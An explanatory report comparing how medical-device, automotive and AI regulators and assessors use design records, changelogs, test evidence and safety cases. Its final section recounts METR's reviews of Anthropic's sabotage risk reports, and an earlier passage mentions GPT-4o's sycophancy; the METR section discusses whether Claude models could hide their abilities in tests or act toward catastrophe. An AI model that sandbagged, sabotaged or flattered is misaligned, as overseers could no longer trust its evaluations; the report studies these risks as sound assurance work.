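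A company can declare that it conforms to the relevant parts of IEC 62304 instead of sending the FDA an account of its development practices. This shortens the submission but leaves the reviewer without a description of those practices to examine. The declaration does not replace the test reports, the version history or the risk management file.

Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard, a company identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and judges the risk that remains. It keeps collecting information once people are using the product. The standard lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, which seems to allow it to choose whatever threshold is convenient.

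The FDA asks the company to write down its criteria for acceptable risk before it first evaluates the risks, which limits its ability to fit the criteria to the results. Suppose the company wrote in January that it would accept at most one wrong dose in 10,000 letters, and its tests in March found three. It would have to improve the product or show that the benefits justify the extra risk. If it instead wrote the criterion in April and set the limit at five, the same results would appear acceptable. A trustworthy timestamp on the plan lets the reviewer tell these cases apart.

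### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

A trace connects a hazard to a test but doesn't show why the test is enough. The FDA has asked for that explanation from makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and companies carried out 87 recalls. The causes included software faults, confusing controls and mechanical failures.

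In guidance it completed in 2014, the FDA recommended that pump makers submit a safety case, which it calls a safety assurance case. The case has to address hazards from sources such as software, hardware, the environment and the way people use the pump.

For a pump that might deliver a drug too fast, the argument could begin with the claim that the pump stops before an overdose can harm the patient. The maker would then have to show that the sensor detects the excess flow, the software reacts in time, and the motor stops on command. A design specification explains how these parts should work together, and tests of the built pump provide the evidence that they do.

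The FDA has not made this its general method. Its 2023 list of software documents does not include an overall safety argument, so reviewers of most devices have to work out for themselves how the requirements, risks and tests relate to each other. Writing one would still be a good way for the discharge company to find out whether its folder supports the claims it wants to make.

### Planning changes to AI devices in advance

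A device maker normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This would be awkward for a maker that wants to improve an AI product every few months. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker doesn't need to make a new submission for later changes that are consistent with the plan.

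According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the company describes in the plan what it intends to change and how it will assess each change. The discharge company might plan to move to newer versions of its supplier's language model. It could promise to draft letters for the same 2,000 discharges with both the old and new versions, have pharmacists check them, and release the new version only if it made no dose errors and left out no more findings than the old one.

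Such a plan is a record of design intent with legal consequences. It also has an advantage over a justification written after a change, because the company has to choose its tests before it knows which ones the new model will pass. But tests chosen in advance can miss a new kind of failure, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o missed sycophancy. Pharmacists who check only doses and findings might overlook a new model's habit of making uncertain diagnoses sound certain.

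A reviewer needs the plan and the evidence from each change made under it. She should check that the change falls within the plan and that the company ran the promised tests on the version it released. If the supplier replaced the model without telling anyone, the company would not have followed its plan, even if the new model worked well.

RAPS (2024) reports that the FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024, adding a section on version control. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Version control matters because one permission can now cover a series of different models, and a hospital needs to know which one it has.

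The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices is less settled. In January 2025 it published a 67-page draft on managing these devices throughout their life, covering risks, data and user interfaces, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* places the final version on the B-list for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and the FDA publishes B-list documents only as resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that guidance on AI is also among the agency's priorities for the following year. A company that relies on the draft should first check whether the FDA has finalized it.

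The FDA is still collecting opinions on how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It issued a discussion paper on these questions in August (FDA, 2026). The discharge assistant would be one such device. Its maker can ask for the FDA's feedback before submitting, and probably should, because a file that satisfies the 2023 guidance may not answer a reviewer's questions about a language model.

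## How carmakers and assessors use design records, compared with medical devices

Carmakers in the United States write many of the same records as medical device makers, but no government reviewer has to read them before a car goes on sale. Assessors whom the carmaker employs or hires do most of the checking. They use ISO 26262, an international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Functional safety means avoiding unreasonable risk from malfunctions in those systems.

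### From hazards to work products

Software in Scania's trucks estimates how much fuel is left and shows it on the dashboard. If the gauge reads too high, the engine could stop in heavy traffic and the driver would lose power steering. In *Industrial Experiences of Building a Safety Case in Compliance with ISO 26262*, Dardar, Gallina and colleagues used this system to find out what a company new to the standard would have to write.

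Under ISO 26262, engineers start with a hazard analysis. They rate each dangerous event on three scales:

- severity, from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive)
- exposure, from E1 (the vehicle is very rarely in a situation where the fault matters) to E4 (it is in one for more than a tenth of its operating time)
- controllability, from C1 (at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

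The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (the least strict) to D (the strictest). The standard sets out the combinations in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. For totals below 7, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose an engineer rates the stalled truck S3, E4 and C2. The total is 9, so the gauge needs level C. A colleague who thinks nearly every driver could steer a stalled truck to the roadside would choose C1, which gives the less demanding level B. This one judgement about drivers affects much of the later work. ISO (2018) requires the company to validate such assumptions, and a reviewer can ask for the results of a trial with drivers as well as the reasoning.

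The engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, such as warning the driver before the fuel runs out. The goal takes on the hazard's ASIL, as do the hardware and software requirements that the engineers derive from it. Every step produces documents, which ISO calls work products. They include a description of the system, the hazard analysis, the requirements, the design and the test reports.

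Dardar and colleagues interviewed Scania's engineers and compared the company's files with ISO's list. They found requirements, a failure analysis, simulations and test reports that linked each test to a requirement. But the hazards had no ASILs, there were no safety goals, and nothing linked the hazards to the design. The researchers supplied the missing documents. Their own hazard analysis found no new hazards, which suggests that Scania's engineers already understood the dangers but hadn't documented them in the form ISO required.

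The researchers also noticed that one document often provides two kinds of evidence. The existence of a hazard analysis is process evidence that somebody carried out that step, and its content may be product evidence that helps show the design reduces the risk. A reviewer who only checks that the document exists misses the product evidence. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, warns that if engineers treat the system description as a writing exercise, the hazard analysis will probably be superficial too. The company can then argue that it has satisfied the requirements, even though it hasn't met their intent.

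ISO 26262 gives written reasons a formal role that they don't have in the FDA's design steps. A company that claims compliance must meet each requirement, show that it doesn't apply, or give a rationale for not meeting it, which someone then evaluates. The standard also recommends testing and analysis methods for each automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and a team that substitutes another method has to explain why that method is adequate. A decision record is a natural place for this explanation, and it is direct evidence here because the claim is that the team had an acceptable reason.

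### An argument or a collection of documents

ISO 26262 requires a safety case, but engineers have disagreed about what the term means. In *Safety Case Standards and Experience*, a mailing-list discussion, Senden (2014) wrote that the safety case is the collection of work products the standard prescribes. On that reading, a carmaker that has filed all the documents has a complete safety case.

Graydon (2014) disagreed in the same discussion. He conceded that the 2011 edition's clause on safety cases only told companies to build a safety case that should "progressively compile the work products". But ISO defined a safety case as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and satisfied by evidence from the work products. The definitions are binding, so a company that wrote no argument did not comply.

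Senden answered that ISO prescribes the documents in so much detail that the argument is already more or less settled. Graydon replied that each system has its own safety goals, so the argument connecting those goals to the evidence must also differ. He compared Senden's view to calling all criminal trials the same because they all use witnesses.

They also argued about Part 10, a guideline that describes a safety case mainly as a way to communicate an argument. ISO (2012) published Part 10, although Senden believed it had appeared only in a draft.

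Graydon was right about the text. In the current edition, from 2018, ISO defines a safety case as an argument that a system achieves functional safety, with the work products as evidence. MISRA, an industry group best known for its programming rules, had published guidelines on writing this argument by 2019. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) began to extend them to automated driving.

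Senden had a point, though, that the argument shows only that a system meets its safety requirements, not that the vehicle is safe. Rivett (2018), in *Automotive Mechatronic Safety Argument Framework*, similarly complains that the argument in the 2011 edition covers only software and electronic hardware, although modern cars use software to control mechanical parts.

In practice, many companies probably do something closer to what Senden described. *Managing an ISO 26262 Safety Case* (Doerr and Stuermer, 2016) points out that ISO gives no practical guidance on developing a safety case or evaluating its argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) reports from experience that the car industry widely treats the argument as "wrapping up", done after everything else. It warns that people who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around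 whatever they have. The discharge company, with 40 decision records and no claim, would be in the same position.

Software can do much of the work of compiling a safety case. *Automated Safety Case Compilation for Product-based Argumentation* (Armengaud, 2014) describes a tool that collects the titles and ASILs of safety goals, requirements and tests from a company's documents and links them. It can find a requirement without a test, or a goal with a lower ASIL than its worst hazard. But it leaves out the reasons for the hazard ratings, and a person still has to judge whether each test suits its requirement. If a tool can generate a company's whole safety case, the reviewer should check whether the company has recorded its reasoning.

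### Independent checks inside the company

ISO 26262 provides for three kinds of check, together called confirmation measures. The required independence usually rises with the ASIL.

| Check | What the checker decides | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation review | Whether a work product gives convincing evidence of its contribution to safety | For the hazard analysis, somebody from another department at every ASIL; for many other documents, another person at the lower levels and another department at D |
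| Functional safety audit | Whether the team carried out the required process | No requirement at A; recommended at B, by another person; another team at C; another department at D |
| Functional safety assessment | Whether the system achieves functional safety | The same as for the audit |

"Another department" means the checker does not depend on the developers' department for management, resources or the decision to release. The checker may still work for the carmaker, but Mectronic's manager, who audited their own areas, would not have met this rule.

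The hazard analysis needs the most independent reviewer at every level, presumably because its ratings determine how independent the other reviewers must be. If the second engineer's C1 rating for the truck were accepted, the ASIL would fall from C to B and the audit would be recommended instead of required.

ISO has changed what a confirmation reviewer has to decide (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018). Under the 2011 edition, the reviewer confirmed that a document met the standard's requirements. The reviewer now confirms that the document provides "sufficient and convincing evidence" of its contribution to functional safety. A tidy report on 12,000 trivial tests, which might have passed under the old wording, should now fail.

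The audit resembles an FDA inspection because both examine the process, while the assessment is closer to a premarket review. FDA staff don't work for the companies they review, but a carmaker's assessor may have to tell senior colleagues that they can't launch a car on time.

### Change requests and software tools

Under ISO 26262, the record of a change begins before the change is made, whereas a changelog entry is usually written afterward. It starts with a change request that gives the date, the reason, an exact description and the version concerned. Engineers then work out which documents the change affects and what it could do to functional safety, and authorized people accept, reject or postpone the request. The rejected requests may interest a reviewer most, because they can include safety fixes that the company decided not to make.

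ISO also requires a company to consider how a new environment affects safety, for example when it puts an unmodified fuel gauge into a different vehicle. By the same reasoning, the discharge company would have to reassess its assistant before selling it to a children's hospital, even if it changed no code. A changelog of software edits would not record the move.

Carmakers must also justify their confidence in the software tools they use. For each tool, the company asks whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and how likely somebody is to notice. If it could, and other checks might miss the error, the company has to qualify the tool, for example by testing it on cases with known answers. The company also has to use the tool within its limits. Toyota exceeded those limits when it used its stack analysis tool on a program with recursion.

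This requirement would transfer well to AI. A language model that marks 12,000 discharge letters is a tool, and so is a coding agent that writes tests. The company could qualify the language model by testing it on planted errors, and might find that its marking is reliable for doses but not for diagnoses. The company would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model.

The rules on changes, tools and field experience are in Part 8 of the standard, which ISO is revising. ISO (2026) lists a draft of the new Part 8 with a ballot date of 14 October 2026. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL did not expect the finished edition before 2027.

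### Proven in use

Under the proven-in-use argument, a carmaker can skip some of the development work for a part with a long enough record on the road. The argument applies only if the part and its conditions of use are the same as before, or very nearly so. The carmaker must also have controlled changes to the part and have a reliable way of learning about failures.

It then adds up the hours that the part has run in customers' vehicles and counts the incidents that could have violated a safety goal. If there were none, ISO sets these minimums:

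| ASIL | Highest acceptable rate of incidents | Hours required without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| A | One in 10 million hours | 12 million |
| B or C | One in 100 million hours | 120 million |
| D | One in a billion hours | 1.2 billion |

The hours come from the same calculation as the limit of 3 ÷ N for passed tests, except that ISO asks for 70% confidence instead of 95%. At the highest acceptable rate r, the chance of T hours without an incident may therefore be as high as 30%:

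e^(−rT) = 0.30, so T ≈ 1.2 ÷ r

At 95% confidence, level D would need 3 billion hours. If people drive each car for an hour a day, 3.3 million cars will accumulate the lower figure of 1.2 billion hours in a year. Large carmakers can collect field evidence on a scale that few device makers could match.

For the discharge assistant, counting letters makes more sense. At ISO's 70% confidence, 120,000 letters without an error would support a claim of at most one wrong letter in 100,000. At 100,000 letters a year, this would take a little over 14 months. But if the company changed the model every three months, each version would write only 25,000 letters, which even without an error would support a claim of at most one wrong letter in about 21,000. The company could not add up the letters from different versions, because the argument is valid only if the product stays the same.

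As with the Therac-20, a lack of reported failures is weak evidence of safety if nobody would notice a failure. A driver will notice when the brakes fail, but a family doctor may never find out that a letter left out a patient's allergy.

### Harm without a malfunction

An automated car can hit a pedestrian even when every part works as designed, perhaps because its cameras can't see well enough in low sun. ISO 26262 does not cover such cases because it excludes a system's normal performance, but three later documents cover much of what it leaves out.

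| | What it covers | Design rationale | Field data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functions that work as designed but not well enough, and foreseeable misuse | The design's known limits, what triggers them, and the countermeasures | The company looks for dangerous situations that it had not foreseen |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Choices of data, model and training, as part of a safety argument | The company checks whether the argument still holds on the road |
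| UL 4600 (2020) | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | Reasons that the safety case relies on need evidence | The company measures whether individual claims remain true |

ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the carmaker knows about them. The carmaker reduces the risk in the known hazardous situations, then searches for unknown ones through simulation and varied road tests. Decision records can help with this search. For example, if the team recorded that it left out radar to save money, a reviewer would know to ask how well the car detects objects in fog.

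ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem et al., 2025) cites it to support the view that a safety argument must do more than consolidate evidence. The paper also calls for companies to write down the terms and background knowledge that insiders take for granted, so that outside assessors can follow the argument. Decision records written for colleagues often leave this information out.

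UL 4600 gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable, but Loba and colleagues note that it does not give a process for constructing the argument. The standard's most useful idea for field data is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a limit that the company attaches to a particular claim. For example, a carmaker that claims its car detects stopped vehicles in good time could count how often the car brakes hard because it detected one late. If the count exceeds the limit, the claim is in doubt even if there have been no crashes. The discharge company could similarly track how often doctors correct a dose before signing.

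### UN rules for updates and automated driving

Many countries, including Japan and the members of the European Union, require type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. They base much of it on United Nations regulations. In 2020, the UN adopted three that concern software: Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, Regulation 156 on software updates, and Regulation 157 on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help.

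Under Regulations 155 and 156, the authority or a testing organisation acting for it audits how the carmaker manages security and updates. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The carmaker has to keep what amounts to a changelog with a change impact analysis for every entry, recording each update's purpose, the systems it affects, and whether the vehicle still meets the rules under which the authority approved it.

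Regulation 156 also introduced a software identification number, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation that applies. The number for steering, which comes under Regulation 79, is the R79SWIN. The carmaker keeps a register of the software versions covered by each number, with hashes or similar data. An inspector can then compare a car's software with the register.

General Motors fitted two different ignition switches under one part number, which shows why such a register is useful. But the RXSWIN only has to change when an update requires a new or extended approval. If the carmaker judges that an update doesn't require one, cars with the same RXSWIN can run different software, so the reviewer needs the register as well as the number.

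Regulation 157 requires the car to record when the system was active and when it signalled the driver to take over. To get approval, the carmaker submits a description of how it made the system safe and keeps its confidential analyses on its own premises, where assessors can inspect them. AI companies that regard training details as trade secrets could offer assessors the same arrangement.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for fully self-driving cars. Countries with type approval can use UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries with other systems, such as the United States. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its own standards in the coming years.

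The carmaker must show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It also needs an audited safety management system, credible test methods, a data recorder, and continuous monitoring after sale. In a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the regulators chose to rely more on the management system, the safety case and reports from the road than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft that emphasises a safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

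This approach leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case. Without guidance on what evidence to expect, two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same file. Regulators have been drafting this guidance and planned to discuss it in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

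UN News reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to do so in January 2027. The later date fits Regulation 185 better, because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

### Reading the records before or after sale

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without prior approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA buys and tests some cars, investigates suspected defects, and can order a recall. Federal law does not require carmakers to follow ISO 26262. An FDA reviewer can keep a device off the market because its test report is inadequate, but a US carmaker's test report may stay in its files unless something goes wrong.

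| | Medical devices in the US | Cars in the US | Cars under UN type approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records | FDA reviewers may see reasons in the design documents before sale, and investigators can read the design file at an inspection | The carmaker's assessors may read them before production, and NHTSA or a court after a suspected defect | The carmaker's assessors and, for automated driving, the authority before approval |
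| Changelogs | Reviewers receive a version history before sale and with later submissions | NHTSA may ask for them in an investigation | The authority can examine the software register during audits and when an update affects the approval |
| Test counts | Reviewers receive test reports with expected and observed results | The carmaker keeps its own results, and NHTSA tests some cars after they go on sale | The authority or its testing organisation carries out or witnesses tests before approval |
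| Independence | Reviewers and investigators work for the government | The carmaker chooses its assessors, who may be employees | The authority appoints the testing organisation, which the carmaker usually pays |
| If the records are wrong | Refusal, a warning letter, a recall or a lawsuit | A recall, a fine or a lawsuit | Refusal or loss of approval, a recall or a lawsuit |

Early review is better for patients and passengers because a reviewer may catch a fault before it hurts anyone. But early review can be shallow. For example, Cardiac Designs got its clearance long before the FDA found that validation records were missing.

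Reviews after a disaster can go much deeper. The experts in the Oklahoma lawsuit had far longer with Toyota's source code than NASA did, and they corrected NASA's account of the computer memory. Their review was a better check than most regulators could carry out, but it happened only because somebody sued after a fatal crash.

Self-certification may be a poor model for the discharge assistant, because it relies on people noticing failures and tracing them to the product. A car that accelerates past 90 miles per hour on its own will prompt a complaint. A patient harmed by a wrong dose may already have been seriously ill, so nobody may think to check the letter.

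### What carries over to AI models

Some of the carmakers' practices would work for almost any AI system, because they don't depend on how the software works. A company can have someone outside the development team judge its evidence, and require more independence where a failure would do more harm. It can analyse changes before making them, qualify its automated judges, keep a register of exact versions, and attach a measurement from real use to each important claim.

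Other practices assume that engineers can specify in advance what the system should do. ISO 26262 arranges development in a V shape, with requirements and design on the left and the matching tests on the right. Loba and colleagues object that this can make the requirements look known from the start. The requirements for automated driving often aren't, because nobody can list everything that might happen on a road. Gaps in knowledge lead to incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete tests.

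Language models make it even harder to trace a hazard through to a test. A hospital may want the assistant to "mention every important finding", but two doctors could disagree about which findings are important for a particular patient. Even if they agreed, no engineer could point to the model weights that implement the requirement, as she could point to a line of code, so the trace would lack a link between the requirement and its implementation. A "proven in use" argument also fails, because the model, its instructions and its patients may all change before the company has collected enough evidence from the field.

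The two parts of a discharge letter therefore need different treatment. In the medication block, the doses must match the prescribing system when the doctor signs, and this requirement is stable and exact. The team in Record 17 kept the language model out of the block and moved the doses into ordinary code, where a car engineer's methods work well. For the rest of the letter, the company has to rely more on pharmacists' checks of real drafts, monitoring after release, and a doctor reading the letter before signing it.

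## What AI laws and outside assessors ask of developers' records

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to write down the reasons for their main design choices if their AI system counts as high-risk. Record 17 could then help the discharge company meet this duty. The duty does not apply yet because EU lawmakers postponed it in July 2026.

### Technical documentation under the AI Act

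Article 11 of the Act requires a company to prepare technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and allow authorities to check that it does. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, several of which match items in the discharge company's folder.

| What Annex IV asks for | What the folder holds | What is missing |
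|---|---|---|
| Key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions, and decisions about trade-offs | 40 decision records | Choices that the team thought too routine to record |
| Relevant changes over the system's life, and how each version relates to earlier ones | A changelog of 212 entries | Changes outside the code, such as a new model from the supplier |
| Test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible | A report that 12,000 tests passed | The logs, the signatures and a description of the test data |
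| An explanation of why the performance measures suit this system | Nothing | A reason to count passes when one wrong dose matters more than many missing dates |

Annex IV requires reasons for design choices more directly than the FDA's design steps do, but a company could comply by writing those reasons after the choices were made. Only the test logs and reports need a date and a signature. The company must explain the design it chose, but Annex IV does not explicitly require it to name the options it rejected. A reviewer who wants to know when the team thought of its reasons will still need the repository.

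The authority can see from a signature whom to question about a test, but the signature doesn't improve the test. A reviewer will probably learn more from the explanation of the performance measures.

The company must also describe how it used systems from other suppliers. Article 25 should make this easier for the discharge company, which bought its language model. It requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will provide so that the company can comply. The discharge company should negotiate these terms before it chooses a supplier, and ask for notice of every change to the model.

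Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form, which the Commission must create. Notified bodies, the organisations that assess some products before sale, must accept it. The July amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies too big to count as small or medium-sized, but with fewer than 750 employees and either an annual turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A small company's product can harm as many patients as a large company's, so a reviewer shouldn't expect less evidence for the important claims because the form is shorter.

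### When the duties begin and who may ask for the records

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The discharge assistant would probably fall under the later date if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

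The AI Act's rules could still become lighter for medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equal or better protection, and where they do, it may limit some of the Act's duties, including those on documentation.

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Such systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Whether the Act applies could therefore depend on how a changelog describes a change. If the discharge company starts selling its assistant in 2027 and replaces the language model in 2029, it would have a reason to describe the replacement as minor, and an authority should read the entry with that in mind.

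Under Article 18, the company must keep its records available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*, these include the technical documentation, the quality management documents and any changes that a notified body approved.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, may see much more than a customer would. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to the documentation and to the data sets the company used for training, validation and testing. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have already exhausted the other checks or found them insufficient. A reviewer of Record 17 would want to read the code early to see whether the language model can edit the medication block, but a European authority would first have to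 use the documents and tests and explain why they didn't settle the question.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy records and ask staff to explain them. The Office can also order a company to keep documents and fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The discharge company bought its model from someone else, so it would deal with a national authority.

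### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission (2025) published a code of practice that model developers can sign to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm.

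Before releasing such a model, a signatory writes a Model Report. The report is closer to a safety case than anything in Annex IV, because the company has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. The company must also describe the conditions under which that justification would fail and explain how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The second of these requirements makes the company name some defeaters in advance. Suppose the company argues that a model is safe because the model can't complete long tasks alone. It could state that the argument fails if the model reliably finishes tasks that take a person a day. If the model later does so, the company has to update the report and can't easily claim that the result didn't matter.

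The company must report all relevant test results and explain how it scored them. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Reading these samples is a good way to learn what a test was like, but five are too few to check the scores reliably. If the grader had scored 10% of the answers wrongly, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one mistake. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and often should.

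Every updated report needs a changelog with a version number, a date, and an account of how and why the report changed. If the company deliberately changes a model and the change undermines its justification, it must finish the update before releasing the new version. For its most capable models, it must generally send the AI Office an update at least every six months.

Signatories also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for relying on particular methods. They don't have to store these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but someone compiling a file for a regulator may also improve the stated reasons, so the AI Office should ask for the original dated documents as well.

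Under another chapter of the code, a company that builds on a signatory's model can request additional information if it explains why, and the signatory should normally reply within 14 days, according to the law firm Freshfields. The discharge company could ask what the supplier knows about errors in long medical documents.

### California and New York

The American state laws mostly concern what developers disclose. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, imposes four main duties on certain developers of frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). These developers must publish a framework for managing risks, post a report before offering a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

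New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk (2026) writes that large developers will have to publish risk frameworks and follow them. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version would have let the public see a redacted safety plan and the state's attorney general see the full one. In the final version, developers send their safety reports to the new office instead.

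| | What must exist | What a regulator may see | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation with design reasons, changes and signed test reports | All of it, plus the data sets, and the source code as a last resort | It need not publish the technical documentation |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | A Model Report, and a record of key decisions and methods | The report, with no redactions except those that national security law requires, and the rest on request | A summary, if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
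| SB 53 | A risk framework, a report on each new frontier model and assessments of catastrophic risk | The risk assessments and incident reports | The framework and the reports on new models |
| RAISE Act | A risk framework and a report on each new frontier model | The developer's disclosures, safety reports and incident reports | The framework and the reports on new models |

California and New York both define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of its annual revenue, so fines alone may not persuade it to publish an embarrassing finding.

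A published framework, like a decision record, describes what the company intends to do. The discharge company will probably learn little from it about its supplier's model, because these laws focus on catastrophes, and a wrong insulin dose for one patient does not count as one under them.

### Four levels of assurance

The state laws give outsiders something to read but don't specify how much they should trust it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them at the lower levels, but assume less and examine more of the company as the levels rise.

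| Level | What the auditors work from | What they can assess | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, this matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
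| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions | More of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect serious deception | Whether the company has deceived them about anything that matters | Not yet |

Auditors should get more access at higher levels. This can include access to the model's internals, records of the company's use of computing power, and minutes and other records of its decisions. Auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

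A company might claim that no grader received a model's reasoning during training. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors might read the company's description and some grader inputs that the company selected. In an AAL-2 audit, they might choose the inputs themselves and interview the engineers. For AAL-4, the top level, they would need to be able to find a grader that the company had hidden. NASA's engineers had Toyota's source code and still believed a false statement about the chip, which suggests that AAL-4 would be hard to reach.

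Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when any assumption stops being true. No one could then rely on an audit of version 3.0 of the discharge assistant for assurance about version 3.4 unless the auditors had planned for the changes.

### Judging the company's case and judging the risk

An outside assessor can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, or gather her own evidence about whether the conclusion is true. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done both.

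METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of test data. It agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. For instance, Anthropic had written that Opus 4 would have difficulty hiding its abilities in tests because it had been trained hard for reliable performance. METR objected that Anthropic had not described this training, which might have covered only short tasks.

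METR also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked it to confirm each one. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer should ask a company how it knows its answer is correct, since repeating the original question may only produce the same answer.

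METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. A single interview is weak evidence, because if a fifth of the relevant staff knew about a mistake, there would be an 80% chance that a staff member picked at random did not.

Some of METR's conclusions still depended on what Anthropic told it. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. It also relied partly on redacted information from Anthropic when it agreed that the report covered Opus 4.1 as well.

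The difference between the two kinds of assessment became clear in 2026, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

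On this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The second reason is weaker, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it. METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument, and a company that quoted only the agreement would give a false impression of its evidence.

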